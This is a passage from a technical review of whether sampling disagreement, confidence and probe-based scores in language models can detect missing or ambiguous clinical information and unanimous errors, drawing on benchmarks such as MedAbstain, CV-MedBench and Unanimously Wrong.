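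This also happens when the gap is visible. In a separate test of 160 questions, Xue and colleagues replaced the decisive outcome with the word "WITHHELD", and Qwen abstained once. The marker alone did not confuse the model, which answered 112 questions correctly when an irrelevant outcome was masked instead and 111 with the complete log. A patient's record rarely labels its gaps so clearly. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* describes a fluent question that lacks one key variable as harder and more clinically realistic than a missing image or a message that breaks off mid-word.

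Each model answered once at a temperature of 0, so the experiment cannot show whether the answers would have varied between samples. A model that guesses at random and a model that always makes the same assumption would both give definite answers, but only random guessing would produce a useful disagreement score.

#### Confidence when the prompt warns of missing information

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) studied language models' stated confidence on 500 questions from MedMCQA, a set drawn from Indian medical entrance exams. In one experiment, they added warnings to the prompt, the strongest of which said that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. In another, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table leaves out Llama 3, whose published figures for the second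 experiment contradict each other.

| Model | Confidence, no warning | Confidence, strongest warning | Confidence, correct option removed | Abstained when correct option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 24% |

Neither experiment removed a clinical fact, although Tahermazandarani and colleagues interpret the steady confidence as a failure to respond to missing clinical information. The warnings were added to otherwise unchanged questions, and accuracy barely changed, so a model that kept its confidence was arguably right to ignore them. Removing the correct option, as Handler and colleagues did in their test, also leaves the patient's details intact.

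GPT-5's average confidence was much lower when the correct option was missing, yet it abstained less often than GPT-4o did. Confidence can therefore fall on a defective question even when the model does not abstain, though the two experiments used different prompts, which may explain part of the drop. The temperature was again 0, so the study provides no evidence about disagreement.

### MedAbstain: the effect of removing one fact

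MedAbstain comes closer to testing the second premise because it removes clinical facts. Machcha and colleagues compared four variants of each question: the original, the original with an abstention option, the question with its key fact removed, and the question with both changes. They measured uncertainty by the size of a conformal prediction set, computed from the token probabilities of the options rather than from repeated samples.

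The method first uses a calibration set, here 30% of the questions, to find a threshold t low enough that the correct option has a probability of at least t in about 90% of cases. For each remaining question, the prediction set contains every option with a probability of t or more. Suppose t is 0.10. If four options have probabilities of 0.85, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, the set contains one option. If losing a fact changes the probabilities to 0.45, 0.35, 0.12 and 0.08, the set contains three.

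The table gives average set sizes on AMBOSS for six of the models, prompted without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. Some of the published step-by-step results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are identical to four decimal places across variants, so they may contain copying errors.

| Model | Original | Abstention option added | Fact removed | Both | Accuracy before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
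| GPT-4.1 | 2.41 | 2.72 | 3.28 | 4.14 | 76%, 60% |
| GPT-4o | 3.01 | 3.57 | 3.71 | 4.48 | 67%, 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 3.61 | 3.69 | 4.37 | 57%, 45% |
| Phi-4 | 3.31 | 4.24 | 3.93 | 5.11 | 55%, 45% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.67 | 5.14 | 4.48 | 5.85 | 54%, 43% |
| MedGemma-4B | 4.51 | 5.58 | 4.75 | 5.74 | 43%, 36% |

Machcha and colleagues report that adding the abstention option had a larger median effect across their models than removing the fact, but some models showed the reverse. For GPT-4.1, removing the fact enlarged the average set by 0.87 options, while adding the abstention option enlarged it by 0.31. Removing the fact also had the larger effect for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, though by smaller margins.

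The comparison also favours the abstention option, because the added option can itself join the set. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4.1-nano's average set grew by one option, from 5.71 to 6.71, apparently because the set already contained every option. Removing a fact left the average at 5.71, since there were no more options to add. The headline result therefore probably understates the effect of missing facts.

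But the sets could also grow without the model's answers becoming more varied. The threshold appears to have been set separately for each variant, in which case it also depends on accuracy. Suppose that removing a fact makes a model wrong more often but no less confident. The correct option would then often have a very low probability, so the threshold would have to fall to keep 90% of the correct options in their sets, which would let in less likely options. Ten samples from such a model would still agree. Machcha and colleagues could separate the two effects by reporting the entropy of the option probabilities, which needs no calibration.

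#### What the annotators found

In the variant that removed the fact and offered an abstention option, models from the Qwen family abstained on 7 of the 49 labelled questions. The annotators thought abstention was right on 38 questions, including 5 of those 7, so the models' abstentions had a precision of 71.43% but a recall of only 13.16%.

Abstention was right on 77.55% of the questions, so abstaining on seven of them at random would give a precision of 77.55% on average. The models' seven abstentions provide no evidence that they did better than chance, though seven are too few to show that they did worse. Machcha and colleagues nonetheless take the models' precision as a sign that they rarely abstained unnecessarily.

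### CV-MedBench: telling clear questions from degraded ones

Liu and colleagues tested sample disagreement directly. Their benchmark, CV-MedBench, pairs 5,029 test questions from three medical sets with degraded versions written by GPT-4o. They measured how well various scores ranked the degraded questions above the clear ones, so the AUROCs reflect detection of defective questions, not wrong answers. The table gives each model's AUROC range across the three sets. The last column gives the rise in accuracy when Liu and colleagues restored the original wording of every question their probe flagged.

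| Model | Semantic entropy | Asking the model how clear the question is | Probe on activations | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52–0.55 | 0.71–0.83 | above 0.99 | 6–11 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56–0.58 | 0.60–0.75 | 0.89–0.99 | 6–9 points |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.53–0.61 | 0.55–0.56 | 0.96 to above 0.99 | 10–18 points |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.45–0.62 | 0.44–0.76 | 0.98 to above 0.99 | 5–12 points |

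Semantic entropy did little better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.62. The models were wrong more often on the degraded questions than on the originals, but their answers were hardly more inconsistent. One would expect this if they filled the gaps with the same assumptions each time. On all three sets, sampling worked less well than asking Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B how clear the question was, and it took about ten times as long.

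These results and the rising entropy that Zhang and colleagues found on questions from the same source can both be true, because an average can rise while the scores of clear and degraded questions still mostly overlap. If the scores in both groups followed normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.55 would correspond to an average rise of only 0.18 standard deviations, and 0.62 to a rise of 0.43. Zhang and colleagues also removed far more text at the extremes of their experiment.

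The AUROC compares every degraded question with every clear one, so an easy question that has lost a fact is also compared with hard questions that are complete. Entropy may rise more consistently between a question's complete and degraded versions than these figures suggest. A hospital would still have to make the harder comparison across different questions, because it normally has no complete version of the record.

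The degraded questions are also an imperfect test of missing facts, because GPT-4o chose for each question whether to omit details, blur the wording or add a contradiction. One original question describes a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant with burning on urination, a normal temperature and no tenderness over the kidneys. The rewrite describes only a pregnant woman who has worsening pain while urinating and "seems generally okay". It omits the temperature and examination findings, which help distinguish a bladder infection from a kidney infection. In an example from the rewriting prompt, "pneumonia" becomes "a lung infection", which may not change the answer. Two annotators checked 200 rewrites for topic, ambiguity and fluency, but not for whether another answer had become possible. The AUROC may therefore be low partly because some questions were still answerable.

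#### What the activation probe may have learned

The probe is a linear classifier that takes the model's activations at the last token of the prompt as input, before the model generates any text. It needs only one pass through the model and reached AUROCs of 0.89 to above 0.99. At first sight, this suggests that the activations encode that information is missing even when the model's answers don't vary.

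Another explanation is that the probe learned to recognise GPT-4o's rewriting style, though this is an inference that Liu and colleagues do not test. In their examples, the two versions of a question differ in length and vocabulary as well as ambiguity, although they describe ambiguity as the only difference. Exam writers wrote the originals in clinical language with ages and measurements, while GPT-4o wrote the rewrites in everyday language. The probe could use these differences to tell the versions apart without any information about what the answer depends on.

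The near-perfect scores make this more plausible. The rewrites contain three kinds of defect, and some probably leave the answer unchanged. A probe that detected only gaps that change the answer should miss those rewrites, but the probe for Qwen2.5-7B separated almost all degraded questions from clear ones, so it was presumably using something that nearly all the rewrites share. The probes also outperformed the other scores with as few as 64 training examples. This fits a simple cue such as vocabulary, although a probe would also need few examples to detect a clear internal representation of ambiguity.

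Testing the probes on a different question set does not rule out the possibility that they respond to writing style, because GPT-4o had rewritten those questions with the same prompt. One example is weak evidence against this explanation. A user asked how to treat an itchy rash, and the ambiguity score fell from 0.82 to 0.39 when the user added details in equally everyday language. However, this is a single case, and the second message was also longer.

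Two control edits would help to separate the explanations. One would rewrite the original question in everyday language and keep every fact. The other would delete one decisive fact and keep the clinical style. A probe for missing facts should react only to the second edit. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the estimates as reflecting "the objective factual completeness of the user's medical context".

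### When answers agree because the model noticed the gap

Sampling is a reasonable way to reveal a spread if one exists, provided there are enough samples and the temperature is above zero. In open-ended answers, however, the uncertainty may appear inside each answer instead of between answers. If a careful model is sampled ten times, every answer might be that the patient in note B is not at high risk unless there has been a stroke. All ten answers have the same meaning, so semantic entropy is zero. It would also be zero if all ten answers were requests for the stroke history.

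The score would then be lowest for the models that handle missing facts best. A system can avoid this by checking each answer for conditions and requests before computing the entropy, and treating ten requests for the same fact as a reason to obtain it.

A mixture of these responses could also create disagreement where there is no real conflict. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, two clinicians gave the same kind of responses average ratings of 0.52 and 0.70 for appropriate uncertainty. The paper suggests that the difference may reflect two defensible policies: clarifying before advising, or giving conditional safety advice while acknowledging the uncertainty. A model that alternated between these policies would have a higher entropy score even though every answer recognised that information was missing.

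### Separating missing facts from other causes

Even if missing facts raise disagreement, the rise has to be large compared with the existing variation to be a useful signal for abstention. Models also give inconsistent answers when they make errors on complete records, and harmless rewording alone changes some of their answers. Zhang and colleagues also found that adding information irrelevant to the task can increase entropy. Hospital records often contain pages unrelated to the question, so a long record might produce more disagreement than a short one, even if the short one lacks the decisive fact.

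*Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) scored the completeness of the symptom history in 150 test cases using OLDCARTS, a checklist of symptom features such as onset, location and duration. It compared these scores with the semantic entropy of five diagnostic samples per case. Entropy tended to be lower when the history was more complete, as the argument predicts, but the correlation was weak (−0.18, 95% interval −0.33 to −0.02).

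A correlation of that size accounts for about 3% of the variation in entropy. The true link may be stronger, because five samples can split in only seven ways, so the entropy values are coarse. The checklist also counts missing items whether or not they affect the diagnosis. But the link may also be weaker, because the study did not remove facts from otherwise identical cases. If complicated cases tend to have less complete histories, their difficulty alone could produce the correlation.

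This link is too weak for a hospital to use disagreement to judge an individual record. Disagreement could still be useful for comparing groups of records, for example to find out whether one clinic's records produce more of it than similar records from another clinic.

### Towards a test on real records

The experiments above use examination questions, test cases or device logs. Real patient records differ from these in ways that could change the result in either direction. They contain repeated entries, abbreviations and irrelevant detail, which may cause disagreement even when no fact is missing. They may also contain indirect evidence of a missing fact. For example, a prescription for a drug that doctors give after a stroke makes a past stroke more likely, and might lead some runs to assume one.

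*CLExEval* (2026) could help test this. For each of 40 cases, clinicians identified the diagnosis and ranked the clues that supported it or excluded the main alternatives. They then produced five matched versions: the full case, one without the name of the diagnosis, one that also lacked the strongest clue, one with the two strongest clues removed or made less specific, and one with most of the distinctive details removed or generalised. Clinicians chose what to cut and kept the text coherent, rather than deleting details at random or having a language model edit the cases. Repeatedly sampling a model's answers to each version would show whether entropy rises step by step as details are removed from the same case.

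The number of samples also matters. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) ran each combination of model and method 500 times per case to compare answers before and after the question was clarified. With 500 runs, it could detect an alternative answer that appears only 1% of the time. But it made this comparison for only four selected cases, with invented or simulated patient replies.

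A convincing test would start from real records that clinicians had judged sufficient to answer a question. The researchers would make two copies of each record, deleting a decisive fact from one and an irrelevant fact of similar length from the other, as Xue and colleagues did with their masked logs. MedAbstain and CV-MedBench both lack the irrelevant deletion. If entropy rose only after the decisive deletion, the missing fact would be the likely cause. If it rose equally after both, the model would be reacting to the edit itself. If it rose after neither, the model would most likely be imputing the missing fact.

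## When every sample gives the same wrong answer

A unanimous error occurs when all N samples give the same wrong answer. This can happen when a record is missing a fact and the model fills it in the same way every time. It can also happen with a complete record, if the model has learned something false or overlooks the same detail in every run.

No score computed from the votes alone can distinguish a unanimous wrong answer from a unanimous right one. If all eight samples agree, the majority share is 1 and the answer entropy is zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. Right and wrong unanimous answers therefore always tie, and because ties count half, the AUROC among unanimous answers is exactly 0.5. A stricter cut-off doesn't help, since a system that answers only when all samples agree still makes every unanimous error.

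Taking more samples helps reveal disagreement if the probability of the model's main answer is only fairly high. If that probability is close to 1, even hundreds of samples may all agree.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call a wrong answer a confabulation if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model repeats because its training data contained a misconception or its reasoning fails systematically. Eryılmaz and colleagues used a similar distinction to explain their weak results on emergency records.

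Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much the distinction affects error detection. They drew 15 random samples for each wrong greedy answer and counted the error as repeated if all 16 answers had the same meaning. The table gives the range of AUROCs for detecting each kind of error, across four models and two sets of trivia and science questions.

| Score | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
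|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probes on its own and a second model's activations | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the training-free scores when errors varied across samples, but usually the worst when the same error repeated. Values below 0.5 make sense for repeated errors. These errors have almost no spread by definition, so entropy ranks the correct answers that do vary as more doubtful than the errors.

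Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer with size, while errors that repeated stayed about as common or increased slightly. Sampling can therefore catch a smaller share of a model's errors as the model improves. The high AUROC of the small Llama-3.2-3B in Testoni and Calixto's benchmark fits this pattern.

A second model may help detect repeated errors, because different models often repeat different ones. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the question and the first model's answer, and trained a probe on the second model's activations. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone detected repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.83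 for a probe on Qwen itself. This method could suit a hospital that rents a closed model, because it requires access only to the second model's internals. The hospital would still need questions with known answers to train the probe, and none of the questions in this test were clinical.

### Repeated errors in clinical reasoning

In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions, called mARC-QA, in which a familiar pattern points to the wrong answer. In one question, the patient takes an anticoagulant, which usually suggests a brain bleed, but has no brain. They ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to 10 days between runs. The four best models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, got 48% to 52% right, compared with an average of 66% for five physicians.

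The models' answers agreed across samples more often than their accuracy justified, and smaller models were even more overconfident. On 8 of the 20 questions that most physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 was right in at most 4 of its 15 runs.

The temperature setting may explain some of the agreement. Kim and colleagues used a temperature of zero where they could, so the small change in age was often the main source of variation. They acknowledge that clinicians are unlikely to meet such questions in practice.

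Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, found a similar pattern in six models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 40 short clinical reasoning problems ten times. On average, 87% of the ten answers agreed, but only 25% were right. One problem describes a patient with severe kidney disease who takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice daily, and asks whether the treatment can be expected to bring various benefits. The models scored close to zero on problems of this kind, although nearly all of them recognised the dangers when asked directly.

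The accuracy figure is less reliable than the agreement figure. When a claim that a drug works is based on a study without a control group, the answer key lists "contradiction" as correct. But Jullien and colleagues describe "neutral" as the correct response in one such case, so some of the unanimous answers they counted as errors may have been reasonable.

Models can also fail to change their diagnosis when the record changes. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases in which the second case replaces the findings that distinguish the original diagnosis from a competing one. GPT-5 kept the original diagnosis in 52% of the altered cases whose originals it had diagnosed correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 61%. The two diagnoses were almost equally probable before the findings that distinguish them were considered, so some pairs may be hard to tell apart.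 The benchmark also measures errors, not agreement among samples. Still, a model that ignores a changed finding may also ignore a deleted one, so deleting a finding might not raise disagreement.

### How often eight answers agree and are wrong

The preprint *Unanimously Wrong* provides the most detailed clinical evidence on unanimous errors. It used an existing question-answering system that samples eight answers, each with a written explanation. If the answers differ, the system retrieves documents on the disputed points and samples eight more, stopping when all eight agree or after eight rounds. The table shows the first round for the main model, Qwen3-8B.

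| Question set | Unanimous first rounds | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (medicine) | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, 100 of the 746 unanimous answers were wrong. A system that answered only after a unanimous first round would have a selective risk of 13.4%, and a stricter voting threshold could not lower it because unanimity is already the strictest. On MedXpertQA, where the system's overall accuracy was close to guessing, a unanimous answer was usually wrong.

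Agreement in the final round is even less informative, with an AUROC of 0.512 on MedQA, because the system keeps going until the answers agree. A score built from 34 features of all the rounds reached 0.696, only slightly better than the 0.681 from the entropy of the first eight answers alone. The study's more useful contribution is a pair of checks for answers that were unanimous from the start.

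### Checking whether the reasons agree

If an answer rests on knowledge, the eight explanations should give the same reason for it. If it rests on a shared error, there may be no common reason, so each explanation has to come up with its own. The first check looks for this difference:

1. Take the conclusion of each explanation. A fixed rule selects up to three of the last five sentences that contain a word such as "therefore" or "correct", or the final sentence if none does.
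2. For each pair of conclusions i and j, use an entailment classifier to estimate the probability e_ij that i entails j, and the probability e_ji of the reverse.
3. Keep the lower of the two probabilities, so that a pair scores highly only if each conclusion supports the other.
4. Average the results over all 28 pairs.

Suppose there were only three explanations, which form three pairs. The two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 for the first pair, 0.7 and 0.2 for the second, and 0.3 and 0.1 for the third. The score is the average of the lower values (0.8, 0.2 and 0.1), which is 0.37. The study calls this score rationale semantic entropy, although entropy falls with agreement and this score rises.

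Among unanimous answers, the score separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA and 0.613 on MMLU-Pro. That is weak, though better than vote counts, which are identical for all unanimous answers. One reason may be that the conclusions often restate the answer instead of explaining it. In the study's worked example, the selected sentence says only that option C is the most accurate description of what an antibody does. Eight sentences like that would entail one another even if the reasoning behind them differed.

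Wrong explanations can also agree. In one MedQA question, a patient who has been in hospital for a week after a stroke develops pneumonia. All eight samples named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, and all eight explanations treated the infection as one caught outside hospital, without accounting for the hospital stay.

### Challenging the answer with counter-evidence

The second check tests whether a unanimous answer survives opposing evidence:

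1. The model writes two to four search queries for evidence against the answer.
2. The system retrieves up to eight documents from a collection of medical texts.
3. The model answers eight more times with these documents in the prompt. The prompt tells it to re-examine the answer critically, but to change it only if the evidence warrants this.
4. The keep rate is the share of the eight new answers that match the original one.

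In the pneumonia case, the queries were about hospital-acquired infections. All eight new answers switched to the correct one, *Staphylococcus aureus*, so the keep rate was zero.

Most wrong answers did not change when challenged. The majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong cases, depending on the question set, and in 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. The AUROC of the keep rate was 0.642 on MedQA, 0.638 on MMLU-Pro and 0.729 on MedMCQA. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answers far more often, in about 54% of wrong cases but also in up to 28% of right ones.

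To find out what caused the changes, the researchers removed or replaced parts of the test and repeated it on the same 746 MedQA questions.

| Documents in the prompt | Instruction | Wrong answers changed | Right answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-evidence | Challenge the answer | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Counter-evidence | Neutral | 12.0% | 3.6% |
| From other questions | Challenge the answer | 1.0% | 0.2% |
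| None | Challenge the answer | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all the changes therefore came from the content of the documents, not from the prompt's challenge to the model's answer.

A changed answer is a reason to refer the case rather than adopt the new answer. On MedQA, the probe changed 14 of the 100 wrong answers and about 27 of the 646 right ones, so roughly two-thirds of the changed answers were originally right. Withholding all 41 would lower the error rate among the remaining answers only from 13.4% to 12.2%. Using the keep rate as a graded score, together with the agreement of the reasons, works better than withholding every changed answer.

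The next table compares the available scores on the unanimous MedQA answers.

| Score | AUROC for right against wrong |
|---|---|
| Any score based on the votes | 0.500 |
| Agreement of the reasons | 0.587 |
| Confidence that the model states | 0.599 |
| Probability the model gives to "true" when asked about its answer | 0.602 |
| Keep rate | 0.642 |
| Average token probability | 0.680 |
| Keep rate and agreement of the reasons | 0.685 |
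| Keep rate, agreement of the reasons and token probability | 0.730 |

Token probabilities alone did almost as well as the two checks together. They come from text the model has already generated, whereas the counter-evidence probe took a median of 114 seconds per question, on top of the 72 seconds for answering. A hospital with access to token probabilities could try them first. But they would not work as a general score in this system, because their AUROC over all MedQA questions was only 0.400.

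### Setting a cut-off with a guarantee

A system still needs a cut-off for these scores. If a hospital tries many cut-offs on past questions and picks the most permissive one whose error rate looks acceptable, that cut-off may look safe by luck. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by treating each cut-off as a hypothesis to test. The user chooses a maximum error rate α and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails, then tests for each cut-off whether the data can rule out a true error rate above α.

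In *Unanimously Wrong*, α was 15% in the main analysis and δ was 5%. The procedure has three steps:

1. Set aside calibration questions with known answers, and try 20 cut-offs that let through 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% of them.
2. For each cut-off, count the n questions that score above it and the E errors among them. Calculate p, the chance of E or fewer errors in n answers if the true error rate were exactly α. This is the exact binomial probability P(Bin(n, α) ≤ E).
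3. Accept a cut-off only if p is at most δ divided by the number of tests. Use the accepted cut-off that answers the most questions, or abstain on all of them if none passes.

The division in step 3, known as the Bonferroni correction, accounts for running 40 tests, 20 for unanimous first rounds and 20 for questions that reached agreement later. So p had to be at most 0.05/40 = 0.00125. These invented results show how strict this threshold is when α is 15%.

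| Answers above the cut-off | Errors | Observed error rate | p | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4% | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 0.0016 | No |
| 100 | 9 | 9% | 0.055 | No |
| 400 | 36 | 9% | 0.0002 | Yes |

An observed error rate of 5% on 100 answers is not low enough to certify a limit of 15%, but 9% on 400 answers is. The method also doesn't require the error rate to rise steadily with coverage. In the table of ten questions at the start of this reference, selective risk fell from 25% to 17% as coverage rose from 40% to 60%.

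#### What the guarantee achieved

On MedQA, the certified system answered 55% of the questions whose first round was unanimous, or about 32% of all questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. These figures are averages over 50 random splits of the data into calibration and test halves.

Only 13.4% of all unanimous answers were wrong, so a system that answered every one would have met the 15% target on these questions. The system abstained on 45% of these answers largely because the calibration half, about 370 questions, was too small to prove that the error rate was below 15%. With a larger calibration set of 875 questions, coverage rose to 89%. A 10% target is a better test of the score because the system has to find answers that are safer than average. At that target, it could certify 22% of the unanimous answers with the larger set and none with the smaller one.

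#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the average error rate across all answered questions in a group, not to the risk for any one patient or specialty. With the error limit set at 15%, 19.1% of the answers in emergency medicine were wrong, although this figure comes from only 42 questions with unanimous answers.

It also assumes that the calibration questions and the later ones are independent draws from the same distribution. A hospital would have to calibrate the system on its own cases and recalibrate it whenever the mix of patients changed or the records became less complete. If it calibrated on thorough notes and then added a clinic whose notes often omit past illnesses, the guarantee would no longer apply.

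### What the checks can show about an incomplete record

*Unanimously Wrong* did not remove facts from its questions, so it does not test whether the reasons diverge when a fact is missing. In the pneumonia case, the model overlooked the decisive fact, which was in the text, so asking a clinician for more information would have been pointless.

Note B shows how the checks could fail. It doesn't mention a stroke, so all eight samples might conclude that the patient is not at high risk. If every explanation says that the patient has never had a stroke, the reasons agree and the first check doesn't flag the answer. Some explanations might instead say that the note mentions no stroke, which is more careful, but the check would miss the difference unless it appeared in the concluding sentences.

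The counter-evidence probe searches medical texts, which cannot contain this patient's history. Retrieving the rule that a past stroke adds 2 points might lead the model to identify the missing history, or it might change nothing. A second model may not help much either. Tan and colleagues found low overlap on general knowledge, but two models could easily both treat an unmentioned stroke as one that never happened.

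The mARC-QA questions come closer to testing how models handle missing facts, because 53 of the 100 include an option to seek more information. In one, a lethargic patient without a brain has an abnormal EEG, and the question omits how long the lethargy has lasted. The right response is to take a further history, but GPT-4o's reasoning was that the EEG might indicate a brain bleed. The main results combine such questions with the others, so they don't show how often the models agreed on an answer when the right response was to seek more information.

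A more direct check would compare the facts stated in each explanation with the record. If an explanation includes "no previous stroke" and the record doesn't mention whether the patient has had one, the model has assumed that fact, even if all eight explanations include it. *Unanimously Wrong* did not test this check, and its results come from three models of about 8 billion parameters, one question-answering system, and multiple-choice questions. With free-text answers, the software would first have to determine whether the eight answers agreed.

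## Can disagreement tell missing data from ambiguous data?

In the CHADS2 example, someone has to obtain the stroke history missing from note B and ask the writer of note C what "?TIA 2019" means. A disagreement score could indicate which step a note needs only if it differed between the two notes.

### Why the answers alone are not enough

Suppose a model is sampled ten times on each note. It answers "high risk" five times on note B, because half of its runs assume a past stroke, and five times on note C, because half of its runs read the entry as a confirmed TIA. For both notes, the majority share is 0.5 and the answer entropy is 0.69 nats. Any other score computed from these answers will also match, because the input is the same. More samples won't help if both splits stay near 50%. A model that miscounts half the time could produce the same split on note A, where the record is sufficient.

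By this argument, a disagreement score can't show with certainty whether data are missing or ambiguous, but it could still be useful evidence. Suppose a hospital finds that its model gives split answers on 40% of ambiguous records and 10% of records with a missing fact, because the model usually imputes the fact. If the two kinds of record are equally common, 80% of the split cases will be ambiguous. If missing facts are nine times as common, 31% will be ambiguous. The hospital would have to measure these rates on its own records, and measure them again after each model update.

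Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove a related result about two other causes of disagreement: a model's ignorance, and questions with several right answers. One of their examples is which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, where metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all plausible. Let p* be the true distribution of right answers and p the model's distribution. Then

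CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The left side, the cross-entropy, is the total uncertainty. H(p*) is the spread among the right answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is zero only if they match.

No function of p can separate the two terms. For any p over K possible answers, the divergence is zero if the true distribution is p itself. If the true distribution instead puts all the probability on the answer the model considers least likely, the divergence is at least ln K, because the model gives that answer a probability of at most 1/K. For example, a model that splits evenly between two drugs may be exactly right because both are equally good, or it may be 0.69 nats away from the truth because only one is acceptable.

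Disagreement is more informative when every question has one right answer, because H(p*) is then zero. If there are two possible answers and the entropy is at least 0.61 nats, the model gives neither answer a probability above 0.7, so its divergence from the truth is at least −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats. This helps explain why disagreement can detect errors on exam questions. Tomov and colleagues also built two sets of questions with several right answers and estimated how common each answer was. For a princess in the film *Frozen*, they estimated 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. Existing uncertainty scores did little better than chance on these sets.

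Their theorem doesn't directly cover notes B and C, because they exclude underspecified questions that a clarification could resolve. But separating those notes is harder still. If 15% of patients with each kind of note had actually had a stroke or TIA, the true distributions would also be identical, so even a perfect estimate of p* wouldn't show why the answer is uncertain.

### What happens to the scores in experiments

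Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested how the cause of uncertainty affects existing scores. They wrote 539 triplets of general-knowledge questions, or 1,617 questions in all. GPT-5 drafted the questions and human annotators checked them. Each triplet contains:

- a clear question with one right answer;
- a question that accepts any of several answers, such as naming one of the two main factions in the English Civil War;
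- a vague question, made by removing key context from the first one, which nobody can answer without clarification.

They tested 16 scores on GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They rated each score by its prediction–rejection ratio. To calculate this, they withheld up to 75% of the answers, starting with the most doubtful, and compared the improvement among the remaining answers with the improvement from a perfect ordering. A ratio of 1 means the ordering was perfect, and 0 means it was no better than withholding at random. For vague questions, only a request for clarification counted as correct.

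The table gives averages over the five models for five of the scores. Semantic density combines agreement in meaning with token probabilities.

| Score | Clear questions | Several right answers | Clear and vague questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
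| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |

All 16 uncertainty scores did worse once the set included anything other than clear questions. Questions with several right answers raise the uncertainty estimates. If a model gives each of N equally good answers a probability of 1/N, its samples will disagree even though every one is correct. Vague questions lower the estimates, because the model's samples consistently answer the same interpretation. The models almost never produced a clarifying question.

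"Lower" here means lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. The scores for vague questions may still be higher than those for right answers, which would explain why the ratios stay well above zero.

The term "input ambiguity", which Goloburda and colleagues use for the vague questions, is also misleading for clinical purposes because those questions lack context, as note B does. The study has no separate group of questions like note C, so it doesn't compare missing with ambiguous information. It does suggest that a high score is a poor reason to request more data, since a complete record with three defensible treatments could score high. A record that lacks a decisive fact could still score low.

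#### Naturally ambiguous questions

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) measured how well the spread of answers identifies ambiguous questions. One of its datasets, AmbigQA, consists of real search queries, more than half of them ambiguous. For example, one query asks for the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust, which is granite for the continents but mafic rock for the ocean floor.

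They drew ten samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B and computed twelve scores from the answers and their token probabilities. Each score separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 or 0.55, after reversing the scores that decreased as ambiguity increased. On TriviaQA, the AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.57, although a language model had supplied the ambiguity labels for that dataset.

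Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations did better than methods based on its answers on AmbigQA, scoring 0.71 and 0.73, but no better on TriviaQA. The AmbigQA scores are far below the 0.89 to above 0.99 that Liu and colleagues reported for their activation probe on medical questions. GPT-4o had rewritten the degraded medical questions, whereas people wrote the AmbigQA questions naturally. The lower scores fit the suspicion that the medical probe partly recognised a writing style, though the models and subjects also differ.

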